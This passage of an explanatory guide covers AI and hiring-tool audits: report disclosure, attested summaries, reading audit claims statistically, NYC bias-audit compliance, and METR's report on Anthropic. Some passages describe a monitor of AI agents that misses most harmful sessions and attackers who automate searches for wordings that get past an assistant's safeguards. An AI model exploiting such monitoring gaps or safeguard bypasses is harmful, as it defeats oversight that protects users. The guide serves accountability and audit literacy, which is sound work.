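Companies often resist giving a regulator the full report because citizens can ask to see government documents. In one such case, EPIC asked the FTC for the Facebook assessments in March 2018. The FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion* (2019) recounts that the agency had to notify Facebook before releasing anything, and that Facebook commented on the proposed redactions until mid-June. EPIC later questioned about 50 pages of withheld material. Neither Facebook nor PwC agreed to release any of it, and Facebook got the court's permission to join the case. EPIC eventually dropped its challenge to the redactions.

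The law did lead to the release of hundreds of pages of correspondence, including the FTC's letters about the scope of the audits. The release embarrassed both Facebook and the agency, but Facebook's confidential business information stayed secret.

In September 2023, somebody asked the European Commission for X's risk assessment, a company document that falls under the same EU publication rules as the audit report. The Commission refused in June 2024, presuming that everything in its investigation file on X was confidential. X published a redacted version that November. In May 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, the Ombudsman objected that the Commission had never examined the risk assessment individually.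 The decision came more than two and a half years after the request and, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026), isn't binding.

These cases suggest that public records requests pose little risk to trade secrets and take a long time. A legislature can reduce the risk further by exempting unredacted audit reports from disclosure, as Illinois did. But a broad exemption also hides how the regulator used a report, which was the most valuable thing EPIC found. A better exemption would cover only the sensitive passages and leave the regulator's letters open to requests.

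If the full report contains instructions for making a weapon, regulators can read those passages at the auditor's office without taking a copy, because a single mistake by the agency could do lasting harm.

### Summaries that the auditor attests are fair

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The company could then protect its secrets, and the auditor could block a misleading summary. This might have worked at HireVue, because ORCAA could hardly have attested that it had examined all the company's assessments.

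The invented developer's audit of its internal AI agents is a harder test. Suppose the auditor confirmed the claim about coverage, found the claim about detection false, and qualified its conclusion on how quickly staff review alerts. The developer drafts this summary:

> An independent auditor examined how we monitor our AI agents and confirmed that our software monitors at least 99% of sessions. We are already acting on the auditor's recommendations about detection and weekend staffing.

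Every sentence in the summary is true, but few readers would guess from it that the software had failed a test. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract might still attest that the summary is fair, because "fair" is too vague to be a good criterion. Readers who can't see the full report can't check that attestation, so they have to trust the auditor about the summary as well as the audit.

Fixed rules for the summary would make the attestation much more useful. The rules could require the summary to repeat every conclusion in the auditor's own words, give the conclusions equal prominence, list the exclusions and missing evidence, and state the number of redactions. A second auditor with the full report could then check whether the summary complied. Under these rules, the developer's summary would have to include the sentence "The software did not flag 90% of harmful test sessions."

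The auditor could write the summary and the company could add a reply, which would be simpler still. The company would lose little beyond control over what the summary emphasizes.

An attestation also covers only the document it is attached to. HireVue's most disputed sentence was in a press release, and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. The contract should therefore let the auditor publicly correct any statement the company makes about the report, and require the company to link to the summary whenever it quotes the summary. Regulators can also compare the versions as a further check, as METR did with the public and private texts of Anthropic's August risk report.

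### What goes to whom

The company and the auditor can apply these rules passage by passage. An outside commissioning party would normally get what the board gets.

| Content | Board and regulator | Customers under confidentiality | Vetted researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, exclusions, criteria, dates and level of assurance | In full | In full | In full | In full, at once |
| Conclusions, reservations and missing evidence | In full | In full | In full | In the auditor's words, at once |
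| Fees, conflicts of interest and the company's rights over the text | In full | In full | In full | In full, at once |
| Test results | Exact figures | Exact figures for products they use | Exact figures, on a secured computer | In the form agreed before testing |
| Open security holes | At once | What they need to protect themselves | After the repair | After the repair; after 90 days at the latest, a warning without details |
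| Dangerous technical detail | Named specialists only, with no copies | No | Only with special clearance | Never, but the summary mentions the omission |
| Trade secrets | In full | Paraphrase | Only where the method depends on them | Paraphrase, until the reason for secrecy expires |
| Users' personal data and names of interviewed staff | No; they stay in the auditor's working papers | No | No | Totals and anonymous accounts |
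| Test questions still in use | Regulator only, at the auditor's office | No | A sample, at the auditor's office | A few examples at once, the rest after the test retires |
| Recommendations, the company's reply and progress on repairs | In full | In full | In full | At once, except details of open security holes |

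## Judging an audit from its public summary

Most people who hear about an AI audit will never see more than its public summary, and many will see only one sentence of it in an advertisement. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information about AI systems rarely gives the precise test conditions or reveals whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. A reader can still spot many of the gaps. Suppose a developer puts this on its website:

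> In spring 2026, independent experts audited our assistant and found no unsafe answers in 300 tests.

### The checks, in order

The first four checks take a few minutes and are often sufficient, because even an excellent audit is of little use to a customer buying a different product from the one audited.

1. Who commissioned the audit, and who paid? The summary should name the auditor, the commissioning party and anything of value that the auditor received, including free use of models. Payment by the audited company is normal. An unnamed auditor is a much worse sign, because nobody can look up "independent experts".
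2. What did the auditor examine, and what did the auditor leave out? "Our assistant" could mean the model, the phone app or a business version that reads a company's files. If there is no list of exclusions, assume that the auditor examined only what the summary names.
3. What were the criteria? Somebody decided which answers counted as unsafe. If the definition covered only help with weapons, an answer that recommended a fatal drug dose would have counted as safe.
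4. Which dates and versions does the audit cover? Compare them with what is on sale today. A developer can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name.
5. What access did the auditor ask for, and what did the company refuse? If a summary mentions no refusals, the company may have granted everything, or the auditor may have asked for very little.
6. How much assurance does the auditor claim? Look for a stated level, such as AAL-1 or "reasonable assurance". If there is none, make a rough guess from the number of people, the number of weeks and the kind of access. Two people who spent three weeks sending requests through an API did AAL-1 work at most.
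7. Who could redact or block the report? If the company had a veto, treat a favourable summary as weaker evidence.
8. Did the auditor write or sign the summary? HireVue's press release changed the meaning of its auditor's conclusion by swapping one word, so look for the auditor's own version.
9. When does the conclusion lapse? Look for an expiry date or a list of changes that would end it. Without either, treat the result as a description of the period that the auditor examined and nothing later.

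The invented statement gives a product name, a season and a count, and fails nearly every check, though the audit behind it may still have been good. A business customer should ask for the full report, and anyone else can ask the developer who the experts were. If the developer won't say, readers have no more reason to trust the statement than the developer's other advertising.

Auditors can publish many details of an audit before they start work. In its November announcement of the OpenAI pilot, Transluce disclosed the payment terms, OpenAI's rights over the text and the material Transluce's staff would see. That material includes the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety case. Transluce also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. It did not name the models, say how it would judge whether an alignment test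 is good enough, or say how long its conclusions would hold. Those omissions are understandable in an announcement, but readers should look for all three pieces of information in the finished report.

### What zero failures in 300 tests means

Suppose the auditor picked the 300 tests at random from the kinds of request customers make, and the results are independent of each other. If the assistant answers a share *p* of such requests unsafely, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

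| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

An assistant that fails 1% of the time would get a perfect score in about one out of 20 audits of 300 tests each. Setting (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.99%, so an auditor who finds no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate *p* is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

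One per cent can be a lot. If customers send a million such requests a month, it means 10,000 unsafe answers.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, the auditor would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that this assistant fails less than 1% of the time. A reader who has other reasons to distrust the product, such as recent news of harmful answers, should not dismiss them because of one clean result.

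The tests are often less independent than the calculation assumes. Suppose the auditor wrote 30 questions and worded each one ten ways. If the assistant treats all ten wordings alike, the auditor has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to almost 10%. The calculation also fails if the developer has seen the tests before.

Hostile users search for a wording that works, then reuse and share it, so their requests can't be treated as random. Suppose that one wording in 1,000 gets past the assistant's safeguards. An auditor who tries 300 wordings at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker with a program that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and after that the attacker's failure rate is close to zero. So a figure of "less than 1%" may fairly describe what ordinary customers will experience, but it is almost no evidence of how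 well the assistant resists attack. To judge that, a reader needs to know how long skilled people tried to break the safeguards, what access and tools they had, and how far they got.

### An impact ratio, and how pooling can hide it

Public summaries of audits of hiring software usually contain far more numbers. The most important is the impact ratio, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines as one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group.

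Suppose that at Employer A, a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Employer B, a larger company, uses the same tool and selects men and women at the same rate.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
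| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,200 (41.7%) | 460 of 1,200 (38.3%) | 0.92 |

If the auditor pools the two employers' data, a woman who applies to Employer A will see a ratio of 0.92 on its website. New York City allows an employer to rely on pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers need not be hiring for the same type of job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

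Pooling different jobs can even hide a disparity that exists at every employer. Suppose a bank's tool selects 120 of 600 men (20%) and 45 of 300 women (15%), while a supermarket's selects 240 of 400 men (60%) and 315 of 700 women (45%). The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75 at both. Together, they select 360 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, so the combined ratio is 1.00. The disparity disappears because most of the women applied to the supermarket, which selects a far larger share of its applicants. Real tools may have a similar problem. A Stanford study found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

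Readers usually can't separate an employer's own data from the pooled data. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found many identical numbers in reports posted by different employers. They thought it likely that the reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same underlying analyses. They often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

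Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 72 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, and 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall from 36% to 28.8% and the ratio to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for real audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked such data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely, but the share was still 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

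For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the city's formula compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth needs to compare the share of each group in that tenth. If 51% of men and 49% of women score above the median, the ratio is 0.96. But the top tenth could still contain 14% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio of 0.43, and the posted summary would not include the second ratio.

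### New York City's compulsory summaries

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. On the employment section of its website, an employer must post:

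- the date of the latest audit and the date on which the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data and an explanation of it
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two
- the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

The summary must stay posted for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The auditor may omit the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still give the group's size and selection rate.

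These rules cover the data and dates well, but most of the other checks poorly. The list does not include the auditor's name, the fee, the access or the jobs for which the employer uses the tool. There is no pass mark either, and the city's guidance says that the law requires no specific action whatever the result. (Other laws against discrimination still apply.)

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how easily a job seeker could find the summaries. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both documents.

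The posted results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, whose larger collection runs to November 2024, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both findings can be true because a single audit may contain dozens of ratios, but they leave very different impressions. Readers need to know whether a percentage counts audits or individual ratios.

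Some of the reports gave little evidence of whether a tool was biased. When an employer has too little data, the auditor may use test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so the ratios will tend towards 1 however biased the tool is. The law requires audits to include the date when the employer began using the tool, but 86% omitted it. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

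#### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department.

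The 17 are potential violations, not companies, so they do not show that about half of the 32 broke the law. The 32 were not typical employers either. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city took them from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. The comparison therefore shows how well the city read the summaries that existed, and reveals nothing about employers that posted none. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and had done a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

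The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to find out why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified. That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities.

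### Why so few employers posted a summary

It is tempting to conclude that 373 of the 391 employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues reject that conclusion, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a summary needed one. They call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for it. An employer may:

- not use such a tool
- use one but not know about the law
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool
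- still be looking for an auditor
- have done the audit but kept it secret to avoid legal trouble
- have sent the required notice to applicants by email or post
- have posted the documents where nobody could find them.

The third reason is easy to use because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software score 60% of the weight and the interview 40% must have an audit, but an employer that buys the same software and reverses the weights does not need one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This fits the explanation, but few employers replied, and one that was breaking the law was unlikely to say so.

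There is also some direct evidence that employers keep bad results secret. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with impact ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Withholding a bad audit can cost less than posting it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that uses the posted summary as evidence can cost much more. If employers mainly publish good results, the nine low ratios out of 386 are weak evidence about the tools in use.

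Other employers may have stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests this explanation, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Stopping could be a success for the law or a loss for employers and applicants, depending on how good the tools were.

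At least part of the shortfall arose because documents were hard to find, as the students missed two reports that the researchers found by sending letters. In their searches, the students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. Nobody has data on how much each of the other reasons contributed.

A simple change to the law could require every large employer to post either an audit summary or a signed statement that it uses no such tool, or that it considers its tool exempt and why. Anyone could then see that an employer that posted nothing was breaking the law. A public register of all summaries, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would make violations even easier to spot. The problem should be smaller for frontier AI, since the Illinois audit duty depends on a developer's revenue and computing power, which the developer has much less freedom to interpret.

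### The checks applied to METR's report on Anthropic

METR's public report of 5 November 2026 on the pace of AI development at Anthropic is a good one to practice on, because METR disclosed a lot about its working conditions and Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

| Check | Answer | What a reader should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning and payment | Anthropic invited METR, which took no fee but got free use of models; one team member was in job talks with Anthropic | A modest reason for caution, which METR disclosed |
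| Scope | How fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks; Anthropic dropped a planned check of how much computing power it devotes to safety | Not evidence that the models are safe |
| Criteria | None, because METR estimated a speed | "Twice as fast" is neither a pass nor a fail |
| Dates | Work from 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Recent, but about a pace that was itself changing |
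| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews; METR did not ask to try unreleased models | Much more than outsiders have, much less than an employee has |
| Assurance | Roughly between AAL-1 and AAL-2, judging by the time and access | Serious work, but not proof against a company that hides data |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative | The main weakness |
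| Authorship | METR published the report itself | No company paraphrase to distrust |
| Expiry | The title dates the finding to October 2026 | Out of date once Anthropic's methods or models change substantially |

A reader can reasonably believe that a small team of outsiders saw Anthropic's internal data and concluded that progress had about doubled in speed. METR's margin of uncertainty is wide, so the finding that progress sped up is more trustworthy than the exact figure. The report is useful to an investor who wants to know whether Anthropic is speeding up, but a hospital that wants to know whether Claude is safe to use on its wards would need a different audit.
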